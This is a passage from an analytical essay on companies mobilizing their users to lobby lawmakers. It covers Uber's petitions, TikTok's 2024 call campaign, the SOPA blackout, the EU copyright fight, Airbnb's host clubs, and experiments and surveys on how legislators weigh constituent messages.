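Uber's campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of lobbyists it hired kept growing. Wen and colleagues suggest that Uber may have learned that mobilizing users had a downside. A simpler explanation is that it had less to ask for. Their totals imply that the average state legalized ride-hailing around 2015, and a company has little reason to petition for a law it already has, though it still needs lobbyists to deal with amendments.

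A bigger problem is that strict rules may have led to campaigns. In 2014 Uber asked its users in Illinois to oppose a ride-hailing bill, and complained in the petition that the bill's insurance requirement would raise prices. Lawmakers had proposed a strict rule before Uber began its campaign. If Uber often campaigned in response to bills like this one, states with campaigns would end up with stricter rules even if the petitions had no effect or softened the final law.

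The Airbnb instrument is meant to deal with this problem but only partly succeeds. The odds of an Uber campaign are nearly three times as high where Airbnb hosts have protested, but the link is not especially strong. A common rule of thumb for linear models is that the estimate divided by its standard error, then squared, should be at least 10, and here it is about 8. The protests may also be linked to ride-hailing law other than through Uber's campaigns. Hosts protest where officials are trying to regulate Airbnb, and officials who are keen to regulate one app company may be keen to regulate another.

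Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the two industries' fortunes may be linked, and say in a footnote that they therefore make no causal claims. They add that their results hold without the instrument. That is only mildly reassuring, because nothing else corrects for Uber's hidden reasons for choosing some states over others.

The study also did not use an instrumental variable for lobbying. Uber may have hired more lobbyists in friendly states, where it could expect quick legalization and light rules, which would make lobbying look more effective than it was. The contrast between risky petitions and safe lobbying is therefore less certain than either finding alone.

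The study establishes only that campaigns and stricter rules were correlated for one company in one industry, but it is still the most systematic evidence on the subject. The opposite assumption, that mobilized users strengthen a company's bargaining position, has had less testing.

### TikTok's calls to Congress

TikTok's campaign of March 2024 is the best-known case in which mobilizing users is supposed to have backfired on a company. Wen and colleagues themselves cite it as an example of users straying from the company's message.

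In 2020, President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the courts blocked his attempt to ban the app. Congress had also been trying to restrict TikTok for years. A 2023 Senate bill, the RESTRICT Act, had 26 co-sponsors but did not pass.

According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *‘Thunder run’* (2024), a syndicated New York Times report, the next attempt began in March 2023, when two senior House Republicans, Steve Scalise and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, met to discuss a new bill. By November fewer than 20 key people were involved, and they brought in the Justice Department to help write a text that could survive in court. They kept the work secret to avoid provoking TikTok's lobbyists. The leaders of the House committee on competition with China, Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the bill on 5 March 2024.

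Two days later, TikTok sent its message to users, urging them to speak up before the government stripped 170 million Americans of "their Constitutional right to free expression" (Freking and Hadero, *TikTok clampdown bill is advancing quickly in the House*, 2024). So many people called that some congressional offices turned off their phones. Semafor reported in *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* (2024) that some offices received as many as 50 calls.

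The callers included students and business owners, and a few threatened to harm themselves or members of Congress. A Republican aide told The Dispatch that some callers were as young as 6 or 7 (*How a Bipartisan Group Overcame the Odds*). Many TikTok users passed on the company's request for votes against the bill. That afternoon the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0. On 13 March the full House passed it 352 to 65.

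### Whether the campaign backfired

Many people in Washington thought the calls had helped the bill. An aide told Axios that the campaign was "backfiring as members are livid about all the calls and misinformation" (*Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt*, 2024). Krishnamoorthi told The Dispatch that it had cost TikTok "a lot" of votes but would not give a number. Semafor cited a Politico report that the calls had enraged previously undecided lawmakers.

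The anger was reasonable, because supporters of the bill feared that a company under Chinese control could use the app to influence American politics, and TikTok had just done so. Gallagher said it "almost proves the point". In *ByteDance Blew It With Epic TikTok Lobbying Own Goal*, the technology critic David Carroll (2024) argues that the tactic had suited American gig companies fighting local rules, and that ByteDance failed to see why its position was different.

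The calls were also poor advocacy. Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*, which strongly opposed the bill, quotes a report that some staff dismissed the callers as uninformed or as pranksters. It contrasts the calls with the 2012 protest against SOPA, whose organizers spent weeks preparing a clear message.

Some complaints about TikTok went too far. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024), the sponsors said TikTok was targeting users by location and offered this as proof of the privacy risk. Axios first reported something similar, then issued a correction. TikTok had relied on ZIP codes users typed in.

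The evidence that the calls changed votes is weak. Nearly all of it comes from the bill's supporters, who had an interest in saying that TikTok had discredited itself, and none of them named a member who had switched. McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the committee that approved the bill 50–0, said the calls had exposed TikTok's power to manipulate, but she had already been working on the bill for a year.

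The bill already had broad bipartisan support when Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced it, according to The Dispatch. The Speaker backed it, and White House officials had helped draft it. The committee members had another reason to agree on 7 March. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *TikTok on the Clock* (2024) records that they held a classified hearing with the Justice Department, the FBI and intelligence officials earlier that day. Any member who was still undecided that morning heard from both these officials and teenage users before voting.

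The margin in the House makes it even less likely that the calls backfired enough to decide the outcome. Party leaders used a fast-track procedure that required two-thirds of the votes (Fortune, 2024). With 417 members voting, the bill needed 278 votes and got 352. It would have failed without the calls only if they had led at least 75 members to vote yes instead of no. The calls may well have turned a lopsided committee vote into a unanimous one, and they clearly failed to stop the bill, but it would probably have passed the House even if TikTok had not prompted them.

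TikTok also doesn't fit the explanation that Wen and colleagues give for Uber. They quote a BBC report that callers had no clear idea whom they were calling or why, but confused callers are not asking for stricter rules. On the main question, TikTok's users agreed with the company, since both wanted the app to stay. If the campaign did any damage, it did so by confirming what lawmakers already feared about the company. An AI developer could make the same mistake if lawmakers were worried about its influence over users. The risk would be smaller if they were worried about something else, such as biological weapons.

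### The Senate and the courts

After the House vote, TikTok took its campaign to the Senate. Jalonick (2024) reported in *TikTok regulation bill’s future looking wobbly in Senate* that the office of Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, received about 1,000 calls. One caller giggled while threatening to shoot the senator. Tillis already supported the bill and continued to support it.

The bill did slow down for a few weeks. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted hearings and perhaps a rewrite, and some senators worried about angering young voters in an election year. It is hard to say how much the calls contributed, because senators had objections of their own and TikTok's lobbyists included Cantwell's former chief of staff.

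House leaders got around the delay by attaching the measure to a package of foreign aid. They made one change the Senate wanted, giving ByteDance nine months to sell instead of six, with a possible three-month extension. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18, and President Joe Biden signed it on 24 April 2024. Some Democrats told The Dispatch that they expected no backlash from voters because the new deadline fell after the November election. Congress made the measure slightly more lenient between March and April, which counts against using TikTok as an example of users bringing stricter rules.

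TikTok and a group of its users then sued, arguing that the law violated their right to free speech. This argument had helped the company defeat earlier bans, and the Justice Department had advised on the law's drafting with it in mind. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The Court held that the government had an important interest in keeping American users' data from China, and that the law did not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

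### How TikTok survived

The deadline was 19 January 2025, the day before Trump returned to office. Shortly before midnight on the 18th, TikTok stopped working in the United States. Users who opened it saw a message saying that a law had banned the app and that Trump had indicated a willingness to help bring it back, according to Medill on the Hill (2025). In its March message, TikTok had asked millions of people to call their representatives, but this time it asked them only to "stay tuned". It now needed to persuade only Trump, who had already promised to help.

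Service returned on Sunday after just over 12 hours. On Monday Trump signed an order delaying enforcement for 75 days. The law allowed a delay only if the president showed Congress significant progress towards a sale, with legal agreements in place, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Halts TikTok Ban, Giving App More Time to Find a Buyer* found no public evidence of either. Trump delayed enforcement again in April, June and September, as the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* records. TikTok stayed online for a year while the law, which the Supreme Court had upheld, went unenforced.

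The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45% of the new American company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance keeps almost 20%. The company licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. The deal valued the business at around $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in a year.

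Users may have mattered more at this stage than when they were calling Congress. "I went on TikTok and I won young people", Trump said while signing the first delay (Malay Mail, 2025). In a later interview quoted by Fortune, he put the margin at 36 points. Exit polls showed Kamala Harris ahead among voters under 30, but a president who believes TikTok won him the youth vote has a reason to keep it running. This looks more like platform power than user mobilization, because Trump was thinking about TikTok's audience, not about anything its users had asked for.

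Trump had other possible motives. On the day of the first calls, he opposed getting rid of TikTok because he said Facebook would benefit. Some people suspected the influence of Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose firm had invested in TikTok, though a spokesman denied that Yass had promised Trump any money. Trump did not lobby Republicans in Congress against the bill at the time, though nearly all of them were about to vote for it. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) describes the eventual sale as a gift of control to the president's friends.

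By July 2026, government lawyers had decided that the administration could use TikTok again. Americans still had the app, and ByteDance had given up majority ownership of the American business. On paper, this is close to what the bill's sponsors said they wanted in March 2024, when they insisted they were not trying to ban TikTok.

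## The view that users are speaking for themselves

The TikTok users who called Congress irritated lawmakers, but most of them did want to keep the app. Defenders of user mobilization start from that point and argue that users have their own interests in a service, and that an in-app message helps them act on those interests even if the company has more at stake.

Digital-rights groups and Mike Masnick, who founded the technology news site Techdirt, hold this view. They argue, in part, that lawmakers often write technology laws without hearing from users. In Techdirt's *Congressional Staffers Still Can't Come To Terms With What Happened Over SOPA* (2012), Masnick writes that Congress had passed 15 anti-piracy laws in 30 years, each after lobbying by an industry that predicted its own collapse. Film studios and record companies could afford to follow every bill, but most people who posted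 videos wouldn't have known that a bill existed. On this view, a company that tells them about a bill and gives them the right number to call saves them a lot of work without changing what they think.

Some people who have run these campaigns agree that users are speaking for themselves. For *The Airbnb 'Movement' for Deregulation*, Yates (2021) interviewed former Airbnb policy staff. One said that a company can't stop the people it has trained from disagreeing with it later, and that more people take part in politics either way. Others thought a public hearing full of Airbnb hosts was more open than a lobbyist's private meeting. Yates replies that Airbnb also held private meetings, and that he found no evidence that such campaigns replace them.

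### The protest against SOPA and PIPA

The best example for this view is the protest of 18 January 2012 against two American copyright bills. The House was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act, known as SOPA, and the Senate had a similar bill called the PROTECT IP Act, or PIPA. The bills targeted foreign websites that dealt in pirated films, music and goods. They would have let the attorney general ask a court to order internet providers and search engines to cut off access to such a site, and payment and advertising companies to stop doing business with it. Hollywood, the recording industry, the US Chamber of Commerce and many members of both parties supported the bills. Opponents said they amounted to censorship and would weaken the security of the system that directs people to websites.

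Fight for the Future, a small advocacy group founded in mid-2011 with a grant from the Media Democracy Fund, did much of the early coordination. According to Boing Boing (2012), the coalition took shape in November 2011 and grew to about 70 companies and advocacy groups. It held its first protest on 16 November, when the blogging site Tumblr automatically connected users to their representatives in Congress.

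The idea of a blackout came from Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia. Channel Daily News reports that Wales suggested it to the site's volunteers on 10 December, after the Italian Wikipedia had staged one in October. Five days later, Reddit users watched online as a House committee voted down about 20 amendments meant to weaken SOPA. One of those users then proposed boycotting Go Daddy, a web address registrar that had backed the bill, and the company withdrew its support the next day. On 10 January Reddit announced that it would go dark on the 18th. Wikipedia decided to join on the 16th, after more than 2,000 of its contributors had debated it.

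By the organizers' count, more than 115,000 websites took part in some way. Wikipedia, Reddit and Boing Boing blacked out their pages. Google kept its search engine running but covered its logo and linked to a petition, which 7 million people signed, according to Ars Technica's *SOPA protest by the numbers* (2012). More than 8 million Americans used Wikipedia's tool to look up their members of Congress. People viewed the blackout page about 162 million times, or roughly 20 views for every look-up.

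It is unclear how many of the people who used Wikipedia's look-up tool went on to call. The organizers' first figures, in IP-Watch's *SOPA Blackout Was Biggest Online Protest In History, Backers Say* (2012), were 10 million signatures, 3 million emails and 100,000 phone calls. A few weeks later, Fight for the Future claimed 8 million "attempted calls". The same number of people used the look-up tool, so the group may have counted each look-up as an attempt. If it did, 100,000 is probably a better guide to how many calls people made.

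The blackout's effect on Congress is easier to see. ProPublica's *SOPA Opera Update* tallied members' declared positions in both chambers before and after it. Supporters fell from 80 to 65 and opponents rose from 31 to 101, with another 41 leaning against. ProPublica found no member who came out in favour of the bills that day.

Counts of Senate opposition to PIPA differed. Fight for the Future found at least 36 senators opposed, up from five at the start of the year, and at least five of the 36 had been co-sponsors. ProPublica used a stricter count and found 37 senators in favour and only 22 against on 19 January, according to Neowin's *SOPA opposition in Congress grows to 122 members*. For example, ProPublica listed Ben Cardin of Maryland as a supporter because he remained a co-sponsor, although he had said he would not vote for PIPA as written. On either count, PIPA was well short of the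 60 supporters it needed to pass. Harry Reid, the majority leader and a supporter of the bill, called off the vote planned for 24 January, and the House shelved SOPA.

Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013) conclude in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* that the protest "closed the deal". The timing makes that hard to dispute. But about 430 members had no known position on the morning of the 18th, so most of the new opponents were publicly choosing a side rather than switching sides, which is probably easier for a protest to achieve.

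### Whether companies led the protest

The day before the blackout, Chris Dodd, a former senator who ran the film studios' trade association, accused technology companies of turning their users into "corporate pawns". Multichannel News' *Behind Google's Copyright-Bills Hysteria* likewise described an industry lobby led by Google that had mobilized its fans for commercial ends.

Benkler and colleagues looked for the leaders by mapping 9,757 online stories about the bills, published between September 2010 and January 2012. They measured each source's prominence by counting the links it received from the others. Techdirt had the most, with 337, followed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, with 315. Reddit had 281, Wikipedia 275 and Google 64. For more than a year, a fairly small group of advocates and technology sites kept the argument going almost alone. The larger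 sites and companies joined from mid-November 2011, and millions of ordinary users joined only in the week of the blackout.

Links show whom other writers cited, but not who paid for the work or planned it in private. Benkler and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses meetings, phone calls and emails. Some of these may be important. Copyhype, a blog that favours strong copyright, describes a planning meeting in early November at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. One participant later said that Google and Reddit attended. Google, Facebook and Twitter also signed a joint letter against the bills on 15 November. Techdirt's *People Realizing That It Wasn't Google Lobbying That Stopped PIPA/SOPA* describes the big companies as latecomers, which is true of the public campaign but less so of the planning.

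Google also made a large difference once it joined. If the organizers' total of 10 million signatures includes Google's 7 million, as seems likely, most people signed through Google's home page, although Google had not started the protest. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Channel Daily News that users had dragged many of the companies along, and that the companies would have lost on their own. Both accounts can be true, because activists and users made the case against the bills and Google showed it to people who would never have read Techdirt.

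Leslie Harris, who ran a digital-rights group that helped organize the protest, calls it a "popular online uprising" in *PIPA / SOPA and the Online Tsunami* (2012). Masnick was also closely involved, so neither is a neutral witness, but the public record mostly supports them. The movement began with a year of blog posts about the security of web addresses, which a company trying to invent a movement would hardly have needed.

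### The European copyright directive

A similar coalition fought a copyright law in Europe six years later and lost. The European Commission had proposed the law in 2016 as a directive, which each member state would have to write into its own legislation. Article 13 covered services such as YouTube that host large numbers of users' uploads. Under existing rules, a host was generally not liable for an infringing video if it took the video down once it knew about it. Record companies complained that this let YouTube pay musicians much less than streaming services like Spotify did. The Commission's draft required large hosts to work with copyright holders to keep infringing works off their sites, and mentioned content-recognition software as one way to do it. Opponents called such software an upload filter and warned that it could not tell a pirated clip from a parody.

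In the final text Article 13 became Article 17. It makes a service liable for infringing uploads unless it has a licence or can show that it did the following:

- made its best efforts to get a licence
- made its best efforts to block works that copyright holders had identified to it
- removed infringing works quickly after a complaint and tried to keep them from reappearing

Services less than three years old with a turnover under €10 million have lighter duties. The article protects quotation, criticism and parody, and the directive exempts non-profit encyclopedias and sites for sharing open-source code.

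In October 2018, about two years after the Commission's proposal, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, asked creators to speak out against Article 13. She wrote that it threatened hundreds of thousands of jobs and could force YouTube to accept uploads from only a small number of large companies. YouTube also showed viewers banners and pop-ups that linked to a campaign page called #SaveYourInternet.

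Some creators then told their audiences that their channels, or YouTube itself, would disappear from Europe. Wojcicki had not said that, though her letter made it easy to believe. YouTube already scanned uploads for copyrighted material, so it had less to fear from filters than from liability for what they missed. The final text reduced that liability by adding the best-efforts defence, and European creators kept their channels.

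Users had begun to organize before YouTube wrote to anyone. A Change.org petition that eventually passed five million signatures was already months old by then. The German Wikipedia shut down for a day on 21 March 2019. Two days later, people marched in cities across Europe, including about 40,000 in Munich.

### Were the emails from bots?

Members of the European Parliament received tens of thousands of emails about the directive, and some of its supporters said that bots had sent them. In February 2019 Sven Schulze, a German Christian Democrat, complained on Twitter that identical messages were arriving every minute from Gmail accounts, and suggested that Google had faked them. A few days later protesters in Cologne chanted that they were not bots.

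Schulze's evidence was weak, because form letters produce identical text and Gmail is one of the most widely used email services in the world. Critics had a better point about the campaigners' online tools for contacting members. People outside the European Union could apparently use them too, so some of the messages probably came from people with no vote in a European election. One of these tools belonged to Copyright for Creativity, a coalition whose funders included a trade association that Google belonged to. That is a reason to ask about Google's influence on the campaign, but it doesn't mean the senders were fake.

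The size of the marches also counts against the idea that software had generated the opposition. Another Christian Democrat, Daniel Caspary, then suggested that organizers had paid demonstrators up to €450 each. The figure came from digital-rights campaigners' offer to cover travel costs for a small number of people who wanted to meet members of the Parliament, which could not account for the tens of thousands who marched in Munich.

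### Three votes in the Parliament

| Date | What the Parliament voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2018 | Opening negotiations on a committee's draft | 278 | 318 | 31 |
| 12 September 2018 | An amended draft | 438 | 226 | 39 |
| 26 March 2019 | The final directive | 348 | 274 | 36 |

The opponents' only victory came in July 2018, more than three months before YouTube's letter to creators, so it is hard to credit the letter with that result. Companies were already lobbying directly and helping to fund the campaign, however. Between September and March, when YouTube was campaigning openly, the majority for the directive shrank from 212 votes to 74. The protests may have caused some of that decline, but negotiators had also rewritten the text, and some members disliked the new version for their own reasons.

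The opponents came closest to removing Article 17 just before the final vote, when their motion to consider amendments failed by 317 to 312. It would have let members vote on removing the article while keeping the rest. Enough members later said they had pressed the wrong button that the result would have been reversed, but under the Parliament's rules the vote stood.

### Why one protest won and the other lost

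Procedure partly explains why protests stopped the American bills but not the European directive. Benkler and colleagues note that the American protesters only had to block a bill, in a system that offers many chances to do so. Once enough members of Congress had wavered, their leaders could drop both bills without a vote. European opponents blocked the directive in July 2018, but its supporters returned with an amended text ten weeks later. By March 2019 national governments had agreed to a compromise and a European election was two months away, so members of the European Parliament who wanted any part of the directive had good reason to accept all of it.

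The American bills and the European directive also had different supporters. Fortune's *The secret behind the SOPA defeat* (2012) argues that SOPA and PIPA were easy to demonize because they offered the average person nothing, and that this kind of campaign works less well against laws that have benefits as well as drawbacks. Artists were also divided over the bills. Techdirt's *Once More, With Feeling* (2012) quotes the Future of Music Coalition, which listed Trent Reznor and Amanda Palmer among the musicians with concerns. In Europe, authors, composers and newspaper publishers campaigned hard for the directive, and Paul McCartney wrote to members of the Parliament in support of it. This allowed politicians who voted for it to claim they were helping musicians.

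YouTube was also a worse ally in Europe than Google had been in Washington. The directive was largely about how much YouTube should pay musicians, so the company was asking users to defend its profits. That let supporters of the law describe the whole protest as Google's. The protest was also concentrated in Germany, which had 96 of the Parliament's 751 seats, whereas members of Congress from all over the country had heard from their own constituents on a single day.

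No one has measured how much each of these differences contributed. Procedure and the musicians' support for the directive probably mattered more than anything YouTube did. The European protesters gained something too, since the final text had more protection for parody and small services than the first draft. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld Article 17 but accepted that large services would in practice need automatic filters to comply. It added that a filter unable to distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. Protesters had made much the same argument, while some of the directive's supporters had insisted that it required no filters.

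### How Airbnb chose its hosts

Airbnb's campaigns are the strongest evidence against the view that users are speaking for themselves. Anyone could join the two copyright fights, but Airbnb chose who would speak for it. Yates interviewed 21 of its former policy staff, who had worked in 14 countries. Fifteen of them had been community organizers, whose job was to recruit hosts and get them to hearings and protests.

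Airbnb developed its methods in a few cities, above all San Francisco. Proposition F, a 2015 ballot measure there, would have limited short-term rentals to 75 nights a year when the owner was away. Airbnb spent more than $8 million against it and hired eleven full-time campaigners who had worked on Barack Obama's elections. The company said it made 32,000 phone calls to the city's 6,500 hosts, several hundred of whom went to protests and hearings. Voters rejected the measure. Chris Lehane, then Airbnb's head of policy and later at OpenAI, compared its users' political power to that of the National Rifle Association and announced plans for 100 clubs of hosts.

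Airbnb later claimed to have more than 400 of these Home Sharing Clubs around the world, with 3,000 members, an average of fewer than eight per club. Yates suspects that many existed only on paper. Airbnb had the most clubs where it faced regulation. San Francisco and Barcelona had six each, while most cities on its list had one.

Organizers typically began by phoning every host in a city to find people with one listing and a good story, such as an artist who needed the money to stay in the neighbourhood or someone who had lost a job or fallen ill. Some organizers described a "three date model", which began with a friendly lunch at the office. By the next meeting, often at the host's home, one organizer was asking about the hardest thing the person had been through. As the friendship grew, organizers asked for more, from signing a petition to speaking at a hearing.

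The company then prepared its speakers. Staff ran breakfast training sessions, edited the hosts' stories and held rehearsals, sometimes flying in colleagues from other cities to help. They also chartered buses and made protest signs. One organizer who came to a protest in an Airbnb T-shirt was told to change it so that nobody would know company staff were there.

Organizers kept commercial landlords away from the clubs. "My mission was actually to keep them away," one told Yates. Another said that nobody wanted to hear from a property manager because "it looks bad." But these landlords made up most of Airbnb's business. In one study that Yates cites, hosts who offered several rooms or several homes accounted for 59% of listings, single homes for about a third, and single rooms for 8%. Even if single homes are counted along with single rooms, the clubs drew on hosts with about two-fifths of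 the listings. In another study, home-sharing made up 12.5% of the company's revenue.

Any organization, including a tenants' union, picks its most sympathetic spokespeople, and one former organizer told Yates that no political organizing is "pure". But Airbnb's choice of spokespeople hid the main issue, because city officials were worried about landlords who had turned flats into hotels, while the people they met at hearings were renting out spare rooms.

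### What hosts wanted for themselves

Many of the chosen hosts agreed with the officials. Most of the staff Yates interviewed said that people who shared their own homes criticized professional landlords, and many of those hosts wanted tougher rules for the landlords. Others complained about Airbnb's tax arrangements or its refusal to share data with local governments. At one council meeting, a host whom a club had brought praised hosts like themselves for following the rules, "unlike these people who own fifteen properties".

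Organizers treated such moments as failures. They talked about clubs that had gone "rogue", and one organizer cut off a club's support. More often they steered hosts towards the company's position beforehand, suggesting what to emphasize and which rules to ask for. One new organizer invited about 200 hosts to a first event and found that almost a third of their anger was directed at Airbnb.

This is the best evidence both that the hosts were more than pawns and that the company limited what they could say. Wen and colleagues found signs of something similar among Uber's riders, but Uber asked for a signature and had little control over what riders thought, whereas Airbnb worked with its hosts for months. Some former staff believed the clubs made the company more accountable to its users, but when Yates asked for examples of changes hosts had won, they struggled to think of any.

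Most of the 21 former Airbnb employees had mixed feelings about the work, and about a quarter clearly opposed it. Former employees may resent the company, and 21 people are too few to represent the hundreds of organizers Airbnb hired. But their accounts fit the company's job advertisements and its executives' speeches, which described the clubs mainly as a way to win favourable rules.

Customer data made the recruitment possible. Organizers worked from Airbnb's list of hosts and their phone numbers, and some recorded what they learned in a database designed for election campaigns. In an article for The Conversation, Yates argues that few users would know they had agreed to be targeted for political recruitment, and questions whether the practice is legal. Its legality would depend on a country's privacy law and the terms that hosts had accepted.

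Airbnb replied in the same article that it had announced the clubs at a press conference in 2015. It said the clubs had "always worked closely with our teams" in campaigning for Airbnb's users, and that it was proud of the work. The reply fairly answers any claim that the clubs themselves were secret, but it is hard to reconcile with Airbnb's website, which called them "independent, host-led local organizations". The reply also doesn't address how the company chose and rehearsed its speakers.

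### How to judge a campaign

Four questions help distinguish users who speak for themselves from those who speak for a company. None is decisive alone, and a campaign can do well on some and badly on others.

A first test of whether users are speaking for themselves is who began the campaign. If users were already protesting when the company arrived, as in the European petition, they evidently cared about the issue. But people may also care a great deal about a bill they first heard of from Uber. Movements that look spontaneous usually have organizers too. According to Copyhype, a founder of Fight for the Future posted on Reddit to draw its users into the fight against SOPA.

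It also matters who paid and what the money bought. A bus ticket or travel grant lets people attend who couldn't otherwise afford to, but paying the salaries of organizers who choose the speakers buys much more influence. It also helps to ask whether the group would survive without the company. One hosts' association in southern Europe, which was older than Airbnb's programme, took no support from the company. A former manager told Yates that both sides preferred this, partly because the group might have lost credibility by accepting Airbnb's help. Yates recommends that governments require companies to disclose what they spend on such campaigns, with a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary citizens' groups.

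Who wrote the message also matters. A thousand copies of a form letter are decent evidence that a thousand people oppose a bill, but poor evidence of their reasons. Lawmakers can learn more from messages that users could edit and from unrehearsed testimony. Identical wording has been the easiest way to spot a template, but a chatbot can now write a different letter for every sender, so lawmakers can no longer assume that varied letters are spontaneous.

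Finally, users should know what they are taking part in, including at least who is asking and roughly what the bill would do. Uber's riders knew who was asking, but the company gave them a distorted picture of what the bill would do. Some of TikTok's callers seem to have known neither. The people whose names appeared on fake comments about net neutrality in 2017 didn't know they were taking part.

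Airbnb's hosts knew that the company was asking them to speak, but the officials who listened to them often didn't. Barcelona gave a hosts' association a seat on its tourism council in the category for citizens and neighbours. Officials can learn about a company's role by asking witnesses who invited them, who paid for their travel and whether anyone helped with their testimony.

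## Do mass messages move lawmakers, and does it matter if they are fake?

Users can affect a law only if officials pay attention to their messages. In two experiments in American state legislatures, a handful of messages from constituents won legislators' votes. But neither experiment involved anything like the millions of comments filed in the United States about net neutrality in 2014 and 2017, and most of the 2017 comments were fake.

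### Two experiments with state legislators

Researchers can learn little from ordinary campaigns about whether messages work, because organizers tend to target legislators who are already wavering. Daniel Bergan, who studies advocacy at Michigan State University, avoided this problem by working with real campaigns and randomly choosing which legislators would hear from constituents.

In the first experiment, published by Bergan in 2009, supporters of a bill emailed some members of the New Hampshire legislature but not others. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of this research on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points, with an average of only three emails per legislator. Three emails is less trivial than it sounds because each of these legislators represents only about 3,000 people. The senders probably used form letters,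 though Bergan did not specify.

*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes the second experiment, which Bergan ran with Rick Cole during a 2011 campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. A consulting firm phoned constituents, briefly described the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. It then connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office, much as TikTok's call button did. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator in the treatment groups and none to the other legislators.

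Legislators in the groups assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The effect was about the same for both parties and for safe and competitive districts. More calls made no detectable difference, perhaps because state legislators hear from so few people on most bills that 22 calls already seem like a lot. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from extra calls, but Wen and colleagues' null result on Uber's signature counts also suggests that extra volume adds little.

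Both experiments probably overstate the effect a technology company could expect. The press barely covered the Michigan bill, and the parties had not taken clear positions on it. Bergan expects a smaller effect on more publicized and polarizing issues, which would include a bill as prominent as California's SB 1047.

District size matters too. Adjusted for population, three emails to a New Hampshire legislator are equivalent to about 760 to a member of the US House. California's state senators each represent close to a million people, so they are more like members of Congress than like New Hampshire legislators. Congressional offices were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. A rough model in *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that 19,000 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress, but it extrapolates from these two state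 experiments.

The number of messages has also become a weak signal of how much people care. It now costs about as much to generate 10,000 emails as 100, according to *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, and so many duplicates and form letters arrive that legislators and their staff have had to find new ways of processing and interpreting them. Legislators may respond to the first few messages, as they did in Bergan's experiments, but discount the thousands that follow.

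Lobbyists would not necessarily do better. *Writing Your Representatives* also describes four field experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbyists' outreach had no significant effect on legislators' positions. But the experiments involved only three lobbyists, who met each legislator once or twice, and lobbyists generally say their influence comes from long relationships.

### How congressional offices read their mail

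No one has run a similar experiment on votes in Congress, but there is some evidence on how its staff treat letters. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed senior aides in August 2016. They got answers from 101 people in 91 offices, a response rate of just under 10%. They asked each aide to imagine that the office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200), whether the wording was similar, which side the writers took and who the writers were.

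Aides' judgments depended heavily on who wrote the letters. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of aides considered the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The share was only 34% for ordinary constituents and 29% for members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Aides would probably see an app's users as ordinary constituents, so an AI company might do better if its business customers asked their own employees to write.

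As in Michigan, the number of letters mattered mainly when there were few. Increasing the number from 2 to 20 raised aides' likelihood of mentioning the letters to their boss by nearly a full point on a four-point scale. Increasing it from 20 to 200 added about half as much, and made no clear difference to how heavily the letters would weigh in the aides' advice. Similar wording reduced that weight by almost half a point.

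These results come from a hypothetical question, and the comparison of senders relies on groups of only 17 to 36 aides. The researchers also did not register their predictions in advance. But interviews with congressional staff suggest that offices do treat form letters this way. Staff log messages by subject and position, use addresses to screen out non-constituents, and mostly disregard mass emails from advocacy groups. One chief of staff replied to a constituent's email, and the constituent denied having written, apparently having forgotten signing a form letter.

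Offices still rely on their mail because they know little about what constituents want and rarely commission polls on particular issues. In the survey, 91% of aides underestimated local support for background checks on gun sales. An unusually large number of messages can therefore show an office that an issue matters, even if the messages are a poor guide to what most people think.

None of this research can establish what a campaign of millions achieves. The experiments compare legislators who heard from constituents with legislators who didn't, but a national campaign reaches nearly every office and leaves no comparison group. Opponents may also respond with their own campaign. The best available substitute is to compare similar campaigns that ended differently.

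### Net neutrality in 2014 and 2017

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Rules based on it stop providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery to customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, has twice asked the public about such rules and received a huge response.

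In January 2014 a federal court struck down most of the FCC's net neutrality rules. The chairman, Tom Wheeler, a Democrat, proposed a weaker replacement that could have allowed providers to sell faster delivery on "commercially reasonable" terms. In June the comedian John Oliver urged his viewers to object. On 10 September websites including Netflix, Etsy, Kickstarter and Reddit displayed a spinning loading icon, with links for contacting officials. One of the organizers was Fight for the Future, which had helped coordinate the SOPA protest.

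The FCC received nearly 4 million comments. In November President Barack Obama publicly asked it to regulate broadband under the part of the law that covers telephone companies, a much firmer legal basis. Wheeler adopted that approach, and in February 2015 the commission voted 3 to 2 for stronger rules than it had first proposed.

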